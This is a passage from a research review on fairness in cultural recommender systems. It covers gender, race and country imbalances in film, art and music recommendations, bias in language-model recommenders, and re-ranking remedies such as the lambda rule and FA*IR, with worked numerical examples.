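Hundreds of people make a film, and even researchers who count only directors must decide how to credit films with more than one. *Interplay* splits the credit among them. *A Cost-Sensitive Meta-Learning Strategy for Fair Provider Exposure in Recommendation* (2024) keeps only the first director listed, so a woman listed second would not be counted.

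A director's race is also a poor guide to the race of the actors on screen. *On-Screen Inertia* (2026) found that white actors held most of the lead roles in Hollywood films from 1900 to 2024, whatever the director's race. Asian and Hispanic directors cast actors of their own background in top roles somewhat more often than expected by chance, but not nearly often enough to change that. A service could therefore recommend more films by Hispanic directors and still show viewers mostly white stars. No one seems to have audited film recommendations by the race of the director or cast.

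Labels could also put women-led films at a disadvantage. A later MovieLens dataset scores how strongly each film fits a genre. *Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases* (2023) found that in genres associated with men, such as action and war, films with a male lead scored up to 300% higher than the rest. This is a finding about the data, and some of the gap may reflect real differences between the films. But a content-based recommender using these scores would rank women-led action films lower for action fans, even if those fans enjoyed them just as much.

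There is even less evidence about countries. *Managing multi-facet bias in collaborative filtering recommender systems* (Vaez Barenji and Farzi, 2023) reports that North America has the largest share of items and ratings in one film dataset and one book dataset. It cites earlier work by Gómez and colleagues, which found that collaborative filtering strengthens this kind of imbalance. Continents are a crude measure, since a Mexican drama and a Hollywood blockbuster both count as North American. But origin does seem to matter to audiences, since *MOReGIn* (2024) found that where a film or song came from affected how people rated it within a genre.

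### When the service also makes the films

Netflix and Amazon produce some of what they recommend, unlike MovieLens, so their catalogues are an even weaker baseline for judging bias than catalogues in music. A company that commissions series chooses many of the directors, and a recommender that matches its catalogue may be repeating an imbalance the company caused.

Such a company may also have business reasons to promote its own titles, and doing so can hide how it treats women. Suppose a service has 100 films of its own, 30 of them directed by women, and 900 licensed films, 90 of them directed by women. Women therefore directed 12% of the catalogue. The service gives its own films half of all exposure. Films by women get 24% of the exposure among its own films and 8% among licensed films, in each case a fifth less than their share of the films. Yet they get 16% of total exposure, so auditors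 who looked only at the whole catalogue would conclude that the service favours women. This is Simpson's paradox again, and auditors would have to analyse the two groups separately.

The feedback loop is also shorter than in music. If a service gives a new series a poor position on the home page, few people watch it, and the same company may then decide against a second season because of the low viewing figures. A singer whom Spotify rarely recommends can still release songs there. A fair test of commissioning would compare how many people watched each series with how many saw it on their home page, but only the company has the home page figures.

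### What art platforms can learn from

An online art platform has less data to base recommendations on than a music service. Most works are one of a kind and most visitors never buy one, so there are few useful purchase records. A recommender can use clicks, but it may also rely on the image, the artist's past prices and the places that have shown the work. All three provide more information about artists whom museums, galleries and auction houses have already accepted.

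Image collections can also leave artists out. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) describes Art500K, a large set of art images that comes mainly from museums. Influential artists are more likely to appear in museums and on the art market, while less famous ones may be represented only by their best work. The study's price data covered 3,480 artists, each with at least 15 works and a ten-year career. Software trained on such data would have almost no information about a painter who has just left art school.

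Museum collections are already very unequal. Topaz, Klingenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity of Artists in Major U.S. Museums*, had online workers research a sample of 10,000 artist records and estimated that 87% of the artists were men and 85% were white. The diversity of a museum's artists was only weakly related to its focus on particular periods or regions, which suggests that an interest in Old Masters doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

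The effects of early luck or favour can also last a long time. Fraiberger and colleagues (2018) found that early access to prestigious institutions predicts an artist's later career. *Crypto art* (2019), a paper on digital art markets, likewise describes how an artist's reputation and chances of staying in the profession depend on exhibiting within a network of prestigious galleries. It also mentions research finding that artists with large and varied circles of contacts were the most likely to become famous, however creative their work was.

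People chose the artists for those exhibitions, so this evidence concerns the data and not any algorithm. Galleries may simply be good at spotting talent early. But a platform that treats past exhibitions as a sign of quality will carry the galleries' choices into its recommendations, whether those choices reflected talent or connections.

A neutral test of artistic merit is hard to imagine. Music researchers can at least check whether a listener skipped a song. *Constructing an Artworld Influencers Network by Mining Social Media* (2026) argues that the cultural value of art is mainly a social product of museums, galleries, curators and others who compete for influence. If so, an audit that uses prices or exhibitions to measure quality would check recommendation software against the same judgements it learned from.

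### A recommender for campus walls

*An Equity-Aware Recommender System for Curating Art Exhibits* (Haensch and Deitsch, 2022) describes OpArt, a system built to choose art for 23 buildings at Tufts University in the United States. Men made 86% of the 1,947 works in the university's collection and white artists made 85%, almost the same shares as in the major museums. Only nine were by Black women. The collection had grown mainly through gifts from alumni, who were mostly white men.

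OpArt favours both artists who are rare in the collection and students who are rare in a building. Haensch and Deitsch used enrolment figures to simulate students' daily routes, then counted how many works by artists of their own gender or race each student would pass. The new arrangement in the table is the one OpArt reached from an even starting distribution.

| Students | Matching works with the current display | Matching works with OpArt |
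|---|---|---|
| Men | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| Women | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| White students | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Students of colour | 1.6 | 7.6 |

The gap by race reversed, but men still passed two and a half times as many works by men as women did by women. Even these gains may be overstated, because the system penalizes plans that need more works than the collection holds but doesn't rule them out. If the penalty is weak enough, it could assign works by Native Hawaiian women to several buildings, although the collection has none. Haensch and Deitsch suggest using such results as a list of works to buy.

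OpArt also assumes that students need art by people like themselves, which is close to the stereotypes about audiences discussed in the previous section. The simulation couldn't test whether students need such art or would like it. The system didn't account for practical matters either, such as sunlight fading pictures or whether a small photograph of a nude belongs in a noisy dining hall.

### How the fields compare

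The last column gives the bias disparity, which is negative when recommendations lower women's share. The film figures measure exposure, while the others measure shares of recommendations or plays.

| Field | Women's share of what is available | Women's share of past choices | Bias disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 22% of artists | About 25% | +0.01 in one offline test, −0.15 on Discover Weekly |
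| Books | 23% in the Library of Congress | 39% to 45% | −0.07 to +0.11 |
| Film | 6% to 10% of films | 4% to 7% | −0.14 to −0.29 |
| Visual art | 13% of artists in major US museums | Unknown | Not measured |

Popularity may explain much of the contrast between books and film. On Goodreads, the average book by a woman had about one and a half times as many ratings and shelf additions as the average book by a man. On MovieLens, the average film by a woman had about two thirds as many ratings as the average film by a man. Software that favours popular items would therefore tend to help women on Goodreads and hurt them on MovieLens. The pattern isn't perfect, because women wrote 42% of the most popular Goodreads books, more than their share of the available books but less than their share of the average reader's books.

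The best offline evidence is for books. It includes three datasets, several methods and an estimate of how much each reader's taste matters. Music is the only one of the four fields with published figures from inside a working service. The film results point most clearly to amplification, but they come from old ratings on a research website, and none of them covers television.

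## What changes when a language model makes the recommendation?

A language model learns mostly from text, so its recommendations can depend on what people have written about an artist as well as how often people play her music. This can help rarely played artists who have been written about and hurt popular artists in genres that get little coverage. Researchers have found that models are biased towards Western artists and critically acclaimed films and make stereotyped guesses about users. No published test appears to show how often current chatbots recommend musicians or authors of different genders, races or countries.

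### Two uses

The simplest kind of language-model recommender names the items itself. Ana types "quiet folk songs for a train journey", and the model outputs songs from its training data or from a list supplied by the service. The request can also include details about the listener. Rampisela used a template that included a listener's gender, age, country and past artists, with a request for ten more artists.

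A model can also write a description of Ana's taste, such as "enjoys acoustic folk with French lyrics", for another program to match with songs. That program usually turns the description and the text about each song into vectors, then looks for songs whose vectors are close to Ana's. This resembles matrix factorisation, except that the vectors come from words instead of plays. *Music Recommendation with Large Language Models* (Epure, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2025) reviews both uses, and the use of models to describe songs.

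In Spotify's Prompted Playlists, an example of the first use, a language model assembles each playlist, according to Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify*. A listener might ask for their top artists of the past five years, plus some lesser-known songs they haven't heard. Android Central's *All to your liking* reported a beta version in the United States and Canada. Spotify's *Meet Studio* describes the company's separate assistant app, which recommends music and builds playlists on request. Deezer's engineers described a similar tool, Text2playlist, in 2025.

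Spotify's Taste Profile, an editable summary of a person's tastes, is closer to the second use, whatever software writes it. It covers music, podcasts and audiobooks, and Spotify first offered it to paying users in New Zealand, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to let users edit the algorithm behind their personalized recommendations*. Tom's Guide's *Spotify just handed you the keys to your taste profile* reports that when users edit the summary, Spotify changes their home page to match.

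### Who gets written about

In the invented example of Ana and Dan, collaborative filtering could recommend artist E only to people whose listening overlapped with Dan's. A language model could recommend E to Ana if a blog had compared E's songs with ones she already plays. But it might never mention an artist with a million listeners and almost no written coverage. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that associations learned from text may favour mainstream or culturally dominant works over niche and local ones.

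Much of the text that language models learn from is in English. Developers often train models on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. About 46% of it is in English, and only 6% is in Russian, the next most common language, according to *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (Kruspe, 2025).

Outsiders usually can't count how often an artist appears in a model's training text, but Wikipedia gives a rough idea. In *Representation of Music Creators on Wikipedia, Differences in Gender and Genre*, Wang, Pappu and Cramer (2021) checked which of Spotify's 50,000 most-streamed artists in 2020 had a page on English Wikipedia. Of the top thousand, 90% had one, compared with 42% of all 50,000. The chance of having a page fell to about half after the ten-thousandth artist and also varied greatly by genre.

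| Genre | Most-streamed third | Middle third | Least-streamed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 85% | 64% | 57% |
| Pop | 65% | 46% | 34% |
| Indie | 64% | 46% | 40% |
| Dance and electronic | 52% | 28% | 21% |
| Hip hop | 40% | 22% | 18% |
| Latin | 34% | 16% | 13% |

Rock acts in the least-streamed third were more likely to have a Wikipedia page than hip-hop acts in the most-streamed third. Spanish-language Wikipedia may cover Latin artists better, but language can't explain the gap for hip hop. Editors seem interested in hip hop, since they changed the pages of its top artists more often than those of top rock artists, but many hip-hop artists had no page at all. Since many rappers are Black, a model that relies on this kind of text could under-recommend Black musicians even without any information about race.

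Women had pages more often than men, by 65% to 53%, which is the opposite of what one might expect. The difference held at every level of popularity. Wang and colleagues suggest that women who get this far in the industry may have had to be more notable than the men around them. Recommendations based on text could therefore be fairer to successful women than those based on plays, though the study offers little evidence about women outside the top 50,000.

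These gender figures cover only the 70% of artists whose gender was on record. Just 42% of all the artists had Wikipedia pages, so the share among the remaining 30% must have been much lower, roughly one in ten. Artists missing from the gender data are therefore often missing from Wikipedia too, which makes it harder for auditors to notice that a model has left them out.

### Popularity and prestige

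Kruspe asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, to name the "Top 100" singers, bands, composers and other musicians, then counted how many came from each country. Most of the musicians were Western, especially American, and the models almost never named anyone from Asia or Africa. Asking in Chinese didn't noticeably increase the number of Chinese musicians. Both models are now old, and asking for a "Top 100" invites famous names, so someone who asks for new music to try might get a more varied list.

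A newer test suggests that models don't simply favour the most popular works. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, gave eight models pairs of films and asked which they preferred. The 200 films included 80 that critics admired but weren't among the biggest box-office hits, and 80 hits that weren't on critics' lists. When a pair had one film from each group, all eight models tended to choose the critics' film. GPT-5.4 did so in 88% of these pairs and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in 70%.

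The typical critics' film had about 26,000 votes on the film website IMDb, compared with about 313,000 for the typical hit. Only 12 of the critics' films were in English, compared with 69 of the hits. So these models often ranked a little-watched foreign film above an American blockbuster. They wouldn't necessarily recommend it, though, because the ranking changed when Jee and Shaw asked for a film to recommend to a general audience.

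A preference for acclaimed work may help explain why comparisons with older methods disagree. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, reports that off-the-shelf models often show weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders but may amplify stereotypes. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that popularity bias was still present. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that language models tend to be less fair and less diverse than collaborative filtering.

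All three can be right. Suppose a model recommends the same 200 critically acclaimed albums to everyone who asks, and few of them are current hits. A measure based on plays would show little popularity bias, but the Gini index would be close to its maximum because every other album would get no recommendations. Whether women or musicians from small countries gained would depend on whom the critics had praised.

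### Users described only by a trait

When a new user has no history, a language model can guess from other information, such as the user's gender or nationality. Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the model is given only one such trait in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*. They gave small, freely available models a list of 500 films or songs and asked for the best 20 for "a girl", "a Muslim", "a German" and so on, or for a user with no description. They made each request five times.

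Of the films Google's Gemma 3 4B recommended to a user with no description, 35% were action films. The share was 40.5% for a user described as "a boy" and 32% for "a male", but only 18% for "a female" and 14.8% for "a girl". In a list of 20, that is about eight action films for the boy and three for the girl. The test didn't involve real viewers, so it can't show how many girls would have liked more action films.

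The researchers used a larger version, Gemma 3 12B, to measure the share of Western films. They counted films from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand as Western.

| User | Western films |
|---|---|
| No description | 91.3% |
| "An American" | 94.0% |
| "A Muslim" | 85.3% |
| "An African" | 96.0% |
| "A Chinese" | 48.0% |
| "An Asian" | 45.3% |
| "A Japanese" | 22.0% |

Andre and colleagues conclude that the model treats users as Western unless told otherwise. That is plausible, but they don't report what share of the 500 films were Western, and it may have been high because the films came from a ranking of the highest-rated films on IMDb. If it was about 90%, the user with no description got a selection typical of the list. The list might also explain the strange result for "an African", since the model couldn't recommend African films if there were hardly any to choose from.

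The study's main measure of bias was the difference between each user's list and the list for the user with no description:

difference = 1 − (items on both lists / items on either list)

Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.55 for films and 0.27 for songs. In lists of 20, adding a trait therefore changed about eight films but only three songs. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The measure also doesn't distinguish a stereotype from a sensible guess, and the researchers ask whether recommending Italian films to an Italian speaker is bias or personalisation. Larger models weren't consistently better. The 4B model's lists changed least for both films and songs, while the 12B model responded more strongly to the traits.

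When the prompt also described the user as an "action movie fan", the 12B model's lists for many of the traits became more alike, and the change was especially large for "a girl". This is weak evidence that models rely on stereotypes mainly when they have little else to use, because two lists of action films drawn from the same 500 titles are bound to overlap. A better test would give users with different traits the same varied viewing history.

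*FairEval* (2025) found that film and music recommendations from larger models, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also changed with the user's stated traits.

### Deezer's taste profiles

The most detailed test of the second use comes from Deezer. In April 2025, Sguerra and colleagues asked 64 of the company's employees to rate written profiles of their own musical taste. To produce each profile, the researchers gave a model the titles, artists, play counts, countries and genres of 15 songs by the employee's most-played artists. They did this for four listening periods, from 30 days to a year, and with three models (Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), so each employee had 12 profiles. The employees rated these from 1 to 7, mixed in with five profiles of other people.

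Participants generally recognised themselves, rating their own profiles higher than other people's. The length of the listening period made little difference. Llama's profiles scored highest, perhaps because they often named particular artists, even though the instructions discouraged this. People with narrow tastes gave higher ratings than people who listened widely, probably because 15 songs can represent a narrow taste better than a broad one.

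Profiles with more rap got lower ratings. People who play a lot of rap may differ from other listeners in ways that affect their ratings, so the researchers controlled for each person's age, long-term genre preferences and narrowness of taste, and for the other genres in the profile. After these controls, more rap still went with lower ratings for all three models, and more metal went with higher ones.

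The genre labels may be part of the cause. In one participant's data, the Puerto Rican reggaeton star Daddy Yankee and the Dominican singer Juan Luis Guerra were both labeled mainly as "world music", while the Mexican group Sin Bandera was labeled mainly as rock. The models may also have learned less about rap from their training text. The results match Wikipedia's coverage, which was poor for hip-hop artists and good for the few metal artists in the sample. Two genres are too few to confirm this explanation, but researchers could test it by giving the models better labels and checking whether the gap for rap disappears.

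Sguerra and colleagues then tested whether the profiles led to good recommendations. They trained a program to match profiles with songs, then had it try to find ten songs a person had played, mixed in with 1,000 they hadn't. Profiles with higher ratings produced slightly better recommendations for Llama and Gemini, but not clearly for DeepSeek. People who preferred popular songs got better recommendations than others, although they hadn't rated their profiles any higher. A listener with obscure tastes could approve a profile and still get poor recommendations from it.

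The study is small, and people who work for a music service may describe and judge music differently from its customers. Newer models have replaced the three it tested, but some participants' comments point to problems that newer models may share. One participant loved Brazilian *funk carioca* and Afrobeat but rarely played either because good tracks were hard to find, so neither genre appeared in the profile. If the profile were editable, this person could add both genres, but only after reading it and noticing that they were missing.

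### Whose work the models choose

None of these tests measured the race or gender of the creators the models chose. The closest recent evidence comes from social media. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts on X by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey. Versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT repeatedly picked 10 posts out of 100, at first from the text alone. Black authors' share of the chosen posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the rejected ones, depending on the model.

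All three models tended to choose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, especially posts about news and social issues. When Pagan and colleagues adjusted for such differences between posts, the gap for Black authors remained statistically significant only for Claude. Telling the models the authors' race and gender made little further difference. Hiding an artist's identity from a model might therefore do little to make its choices more equal if the model favours a writing style that is more common in some artists' biographies and reviews than in others'.

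The models also tended to choose posts by people who already had large audiences. The people whose posts were chosen averaged about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for the rest, even when the models couldn't see follower counts. When the models could see likes and reposts, that average rose to about 116,000. A music service that gave a language model play counts along with descriptions could increase popularity bias in the same way.

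Results from other fields are mixed. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked three models to recommend academic papers and found that the recommended authors did not differ significantly from the real mix of authors in gender, race or country. Most authors in both groups were men, so the models repeated the imbalance without increasing it. But *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that AI assistants leaned towards American brands and places. ChatGPT, for example, ranked the United States first among wine regions.

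### Drummers and harpists

Models also associate musical instruments with gender. In *Symphony of Bias*, Farsi, Bali and colleagues (2026) gave ten models sentences such as "A person is playing an instrument in a small classroom", with the instrument named in the text, shown in a picture or played in a recording. The models rated how likely the player was to be male, female or non-binary, from "very low" to "very high". The researchers converted these ratings to numbers from 1 to 5 and divided each by the sum of the three.

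If a model gives a harpist 5 for female, 3 for male and 2 for non-binary, women get 50% of the total and men 30%, a lean of 0.20 towards women. Across 22 instruments and ten models, 92% of the results leaned towards the usual stereotype. The harp had the strongest average lean, at 0.146 towards women, while drums leaned towards men by 0.072.

The 92% figure is based on the direction of each lean, regardless of size. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, had a lean of 0.219 for the harp, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lean of only 0.002 for the harp and close to zero for every other instrument. Most of the other models were small, so the overall figure may exaggerate the problem in the large models that people use now.

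Stereotypes were strongest when the models had only text and weakest when they were given a recording. Farsi and colleagues suggest that this is because text states these associations openly, in phrases like "female flautist". Stereotypes may also have been weaker with recordings because one of the two audio models recognised fewer than 10% of the instruments by their sound. The study didn't test recommendations. To find out whether these associations affect musicians, researchers could ask chatbots for "great drummers" and "great harpists" and compare the answers with the actual mix of people who play those instruments.

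### Generated music

A service can also answer a request with newly generated music, which may be less varied than real music. Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, used four commercial generators to make about 73,000 tracks in the styles of artists from 79 countries. According to software that compares recordings, the tracks were generally closest to real music for North America and furthest from it for parts of Africa and South Asia. For five of the six regional genres with the worst scores, the generator Mureka produced tracks that were closer to real pop and rock than to real music in the requested genre. Tracks from another generator, Suno, also drifted towards pop when the requested genre was opera or ghazal, a form of sung poetry popular in South Asia. The generators date from spring 2025, and the comparison software may be less reliable for music that was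 rare in its training data, although human listeners confirmed the drift in selected examples.

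## Can changing the ranking correct the imbalance?

In simulations, reordering recommendations gives women artists more exposure, and small changes make the list only slightly less accurate. Nobody seems to have published a trial with real listeners, who can skip songs they don't like. Some reordering rules mainly help women who were already near the top of the list, while others bring in women whom the software would have left out.

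### What artists asked for

Before designing a remedy, Ferraro and colleagues interviewed nine artists for their 2021 paper. Seven were men and two were women, and their music ranged from flamenco to dubstep. They mostly opposed services influencing which styles people listen to, but all nine thought services should promote music by women. A newcomer wanted women's share to rise gradually, because listeners might dislike a sudden change and leave. Two others argued for a 50% share, and one of them also wanted 20 to 30% local artists.

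This agreement is less striking than it sounds, because the interviewers raised gender themselves in follow-up questions. Dinnissen and Bauer (2023), in *Amplifying Artists' Voices*, found much more disagreement when they asked 17 artists in the Netherlands similar questions in early 2022. The table shows how many of the artists held each view on whether services should step in to balance gender.

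| Artists | In favour | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Women | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonbinary | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The seven men in the first study all supported promoting women, so the mix of genders can't explain the difference. The first group came from Spanish-speaking countries, and attitudes may vary by country, but both samples are too small to show this. The two groups also differed on genre. All the Dutch artists wanted services to push people beyond their usual music.

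Some of the Dutch artists thought that choosing music by gender was patronising. One man said that someone who listens only to men probably has a reason. A woman who was undecided objected that women "are not some kind of helpless children". An artist in the first study argued that every recommendation influences people somehow, so no ranking is impartial. That is a good reply to anyone who considers the present ranking neutral, but it doesn't settle whether listeners should be able to refuse the change.

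Several Dutch artists suggested sliders or filters that let listeners decide for themselves. Another proposed filling 80% of recommendations with what a person already likes and 20% with something else. Sliders would respect listeners' choices, but the people most likely to use one to hear more women are probably those who already want to.

### Moving men down the list

Ferraro and colleagues turned the request for gradual change into a simple re-ranking rule. The ordinary software ranks the artists, and a second step then moves every man down by λ places. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty in matrix factorisation.)

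Suppose Ana's list of ten has women at ranks 4 and 9. With λ = 5, the software adds 5 to each man's rank, so the man at rank 1 gets the number 6, and the women keep their 4 and 9. When the software sorts everyone by these numbers, the women come first and fifth. On the logarithmic curve, their share of exposure rises from 16% to 31%.

The rule never changes the order among the men or among the women. A woman passes only the men who were fewer than λ places above her, so with λ = 5 a woman in 50th place still cannot reach the top ten.

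The researchers tested the rule on the newer Last.fm collection from their audit. In each of 20 rounds, an alternating least squares model recommended ten artists to each listener, the rule reordered the recommendations, and the simulation counted all ten as played. The model then retrained on the enlarged data. Women made up 25.26% of past listening. Their share of recommendations ended up almost 2 percentage points above that with λ = 7 and more than 6 points above it with λ = 20, which is still far from half.

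The accuracy score fell by an average of 2.2% with λ = 5, 4.9% with λ = 7, 6.7% with λ = 10 and 15% with λ = 20. This test counts a recommendation as correct only if the listener had already played the artist. Recommending a woman whom the listener had never heard but would have loved counts as a mistake, so the recommendations may have worsened less for listeners than the score did. They may also have worsened more, if people find unfamiliar music tiresome.

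### Did the rule break the loop?

The reported gains compare the new recommendations with past listening, not with what the unaltered system would have recommended. That system's recommendations started very close to past listening, but the paper shows how they changed later only in a graph. *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (Bauer and Ferraro, 2023) reports a similar 20-round simulation on the older Last.fm collection, in which women's share of recommendations stayed stable without re-ranking. So the λ rule raised women's share, but that share might not have fallen without it.

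The artificial listeners also limit what the first simulation can show. They played all ten artists, so the order within the ten did not affect what they heard. The rule could influence the next round only by moving women into the top ten. The feedback loop therefore left out any benefit of being first instead of fourth, which is the main reason for reordering a list.

The gains are also smaller than one would expect from the rule alone. If a quarter of the artists in a long ranking were women, spread evenly, λ = 7 would immediately raise women's share of the top ten to about 38%. Even in the earlier example, where some listeners get mostly women and others hardly any, the share would reach about 34%. The researchers report only about 27%, and they don't give the length of the list they reordered. A short list could explain the difference, because it would have contained few extra women to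 move into the top ten.

As the rounds went on, the rule had to move fewer artists because the retrained model was already ranking women higher. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers described this as breaking the feedback loop. But their simulated listeners accepted every recommendation, so retraining was bound to reinforce whatever the model recommended. With real listeners on YouTube Music, the loop instead cancelled a boost for new releases because too few people clicked on them.

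Bauer and Ferraro later reached a more cautious conclusion. They compared the unaltered model with several remedies, including one that moved the highest-ranked woman to the top of each list and one that alternated women and men. Women's exposure differed between the methods but stayed steady from round to round, and they concluded that none of the methods broke the loop. Moving one woman to the top barely raised women's overall share and reduced the accuracy score by 13%. The small gain makes sense because these listeners also played all ten artists, so moving a woman who was already on the list to the top didn't change the training data.

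### Is the software more important than the listener?

*It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro and colleagues, 2024) compared how much re-ranking and listeners' behaviour affect women's exposure. It covered 78,021 listeners and two recommenders, IALS and BPR. The researchers combined each recommender with several re-ranking rules and the four simulated listeners described earlier, and ran each combination for five rounds. They tested λ = 5 and λ = 7, as well as MoveUp, which puts the first woman at the top, and FA\*IR, which sets a minimum number of women at each point in the list.

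The choice of rule made much more difference than the type of listener. Women's exposure was highest with λ = 7. Both λ rules improved it more than MoveUp did, and FA\*IR improved it least. The paper's title sums up its conclusion that the recommender matters more than its users.

That conclusion depends on how biased the users are, and even the biased listeners in this simulation were only 10% more likely to play men. Suppose a quarter of the recommended artists are women, and a listener has a 50% chance of playing each woman and a 55% chance of playing each man. Women would then get about 23% of the plays, slightly less than their share of the list. If the listener were twice as likely to play the men, women would get only 14%. The researchers plan to test stronger biases.

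The listeners also had little time to influence the model. Those who might stop after any artist played an average of 1.6 artists per list, or about eight over the five rounds. Everyone in the data had already played at least 15 artists, many of them probably more than once. Listeners who played everything added 50 plays each, but they showed no gender bias.

The comparison is also uneven because the study measured exposure after the re-ranking. A rule that moves women up improves that measure directly, while listeners could affect it only through what the model learned from their plays. The results are good evidence that a rule can keep women near the top of the list when listeners are mildly biased. They don't show how many people would play those women's songs, or whether a service would keep using the rule if many people skipped them.

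### Why FA\*IR did so little

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) designed the *FA\*IR* method for ranking people, such as job candidates. The operator chooses a minimum share for a protected group, and the software checks the group's numbers at each rank. A list usually fails if chance would produce numbers that low less than 10% of the time. If women must make up at least 50%, each place is treated as a coin toss, with heads for a woman. Three tosses without heads happen 12.5% of the time, so a list can start with three men. Four tosses without heads happen only 6.25% of the time, so the list must include a woman by rank 4. The same calculation requires a second woman by rank 7 and a third by rank 9.

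A list of seven men and three women can meet a 50% target for women. Checking every rank increases the risk of rejecting a fair list by accident, so Zehlike and colleagues lower the 10% limit, which makes the full method even more lenient. For a list of 40, the corrected limit requires only one woman in the first five places and two in the first nine.

The next table applies each rule to Ana's list, with FA\*IR in its simpler, uncorrected form. It assumes that the next woman in the full ranking is 20th and that there are no others in the top 30.

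| Rule | Women's ranks | Women's exposure, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 and 9 | 16% |
| MoveUp | 1 and 9 | 29% |
| λ = 5 | 1 and 5 | 31% |
| FA\*IR, 50% target | 4, 7 and 9 | 23% |
| λ = 20 | 1, 2 and 3 | 47% |

FA\*IR puts more women on the list than MoveUp does but gives them less exposure, because it puts them lower. This matches the pattern in the 2024 simulation. There, FA\*IR also closed the gap that had left women's exposure more concentrated than men's, particularly with IALS, an advantage that total exposure doesn't show. The example may explain why, since FA\*IR brings in the woman from 20th place, while MoveUp and λ = 5 only rearrange the two women already on the list.

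A rule that helps women as a group can give most of the benefit to stars. If the same singer is the highest-ranked woman in 600 of 1,000 lists, MoveUp puts her first in all 600. Women's share of the top 100 artists has been rising anyway, from 26% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, according to RouteNote, which cites Chartmetric. A service that wants to help lesser-known women would need to check how many different women gain exposure, as well as how much exposure women get in total.

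### Targets, calibration and training

Some methods let the operator set a target share of the recommendations for each group. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes one such method, in which the targets can be chosen to satisfy different definitions of fairness. The method puts each person in exactly one group, so an artist who is both a woman and Australian needs a combined category. Three genders and 20 countries make 60 categories, far more than a list of ten can represent, so a service would have to balance them over many lists.

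Calibrating each list to the listener's history could correct a drop in women's share like the one on Discover Weekly. But it wouldn't raise women's share above its level in that history, so someone who has played almost no music by women would still get almost none.

Another possible aim is to spread recommendations more evenly over all items, without using gender. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) tested three re-ranking methods for this on Last.fm data. The table shows how they changed ItemKNN's recommendations. Jain's index is 1 when every item gets the same number of recommendations.

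| Re-ranking method | Accuracy (nDCG) | Evenness (Jain's index) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.042 |
| GS | 0.241 | 0.046 |
| BC | 0.181 | 0.101 |
| CM | 0.119 | 0.094 |

GS lost almost no accuracy but changed very little. BC more than doubled the index and lost 26% of the accuracy. CM lost 51% and did slightly worse than BC on this index, though better on some other measures of evenness. So a loss of accuracy doesn't guarantee a matching gain in fairness.

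Researchers can also change how they train the model instead of reordering its output. In their 2023 study, Bauer and Ferraro split the male artists into two groups and trained a separate model on each group plus all the women, so that each model learned from similar numbers of women and men. When they combined the two models' scores, women had a better chance of reaching the final list because both models had scored them.

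This increased the number of different women in the top 100 recommendations only modestly, since every method recommended between about 2,650 and 2,850 women. It also lost accuracy faster than the other remedies as the rounds continued. A service might still prefer it to re-ranking, because it doesn't push any particular man down a finished list.

### Reserving places for new artists

These methods can do little for a singer whom the software can't yet score. One solution is to guarantee every new work a small audience. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a live system that picks 200 users for each new item as soon as its creator uploads it. The ordinary recommender can then learn from their reactions. To see whether it does, the engineers count how many new items later reach a much larger audience.

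Two hundred people are enough to give a rough idea of a song's appeal. If 5% of all listeners would save a song, the share in a sample of 200 will usually be between 2% and 8%. The test can distinguish this song from one that 15% would save, but not reliably from one that 7% would save. The choice of audience also matters, since 200 R&B fans would be a poor test for Lena, the invented folk singer whom a distributor filed under R&B.

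Guaranteeing each upload an audience would use up a lot of listening time. Deezer received roughly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, and giving each one 200 listeners would take 18 million plays a day. A service would therefore have to filter uploads first, and the filter could also leave creators out.

Reserving places for undiscovered artists doesn't require gender labels, but it may not help women as a group. Judging by Chartmetric's data, women would get about 17% of places shared equally among undiscovered solo acts, less than the roughly one quarter of listening they get now. Individual unknown women could still gain a great deal. Bauer argued in 2019 for "reasonable opportunities" for both stars and little-known artists, and reserved places suit that aim better than they suit a target for women's share.

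### Labels and the law

Rules such as λ need a gender label for every artist. The simulations left out artists without one, but a streaming service still has to rank them. If it treats them like men, labelled women will overtake unlabelled women, and if it treats them like women, unlabelled men will move up. Gender labels are often missing, so either choice could put many artists in the wrong place.

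Guessing gender from an artist's voice would create new errors. A metal singer told Dinnissen and Bauer that listeners in her genre sometimes can't tell whether a singer is a man or a woman, and she asked services not to guess. Asking artists directly would be more accurate, but some may not want to answer, and services would need to include options for nonbinary artists and bands.

However, avoiding gender labels doesn't make software neutral. Bauer pointed out that a system that matches songs by the sound of the singer's voice would probably recommend singers of the same gender. A service needs some gender labels to check for this effect. It could limit the privacy risk by using them only for audits and not for ranking individual artists.

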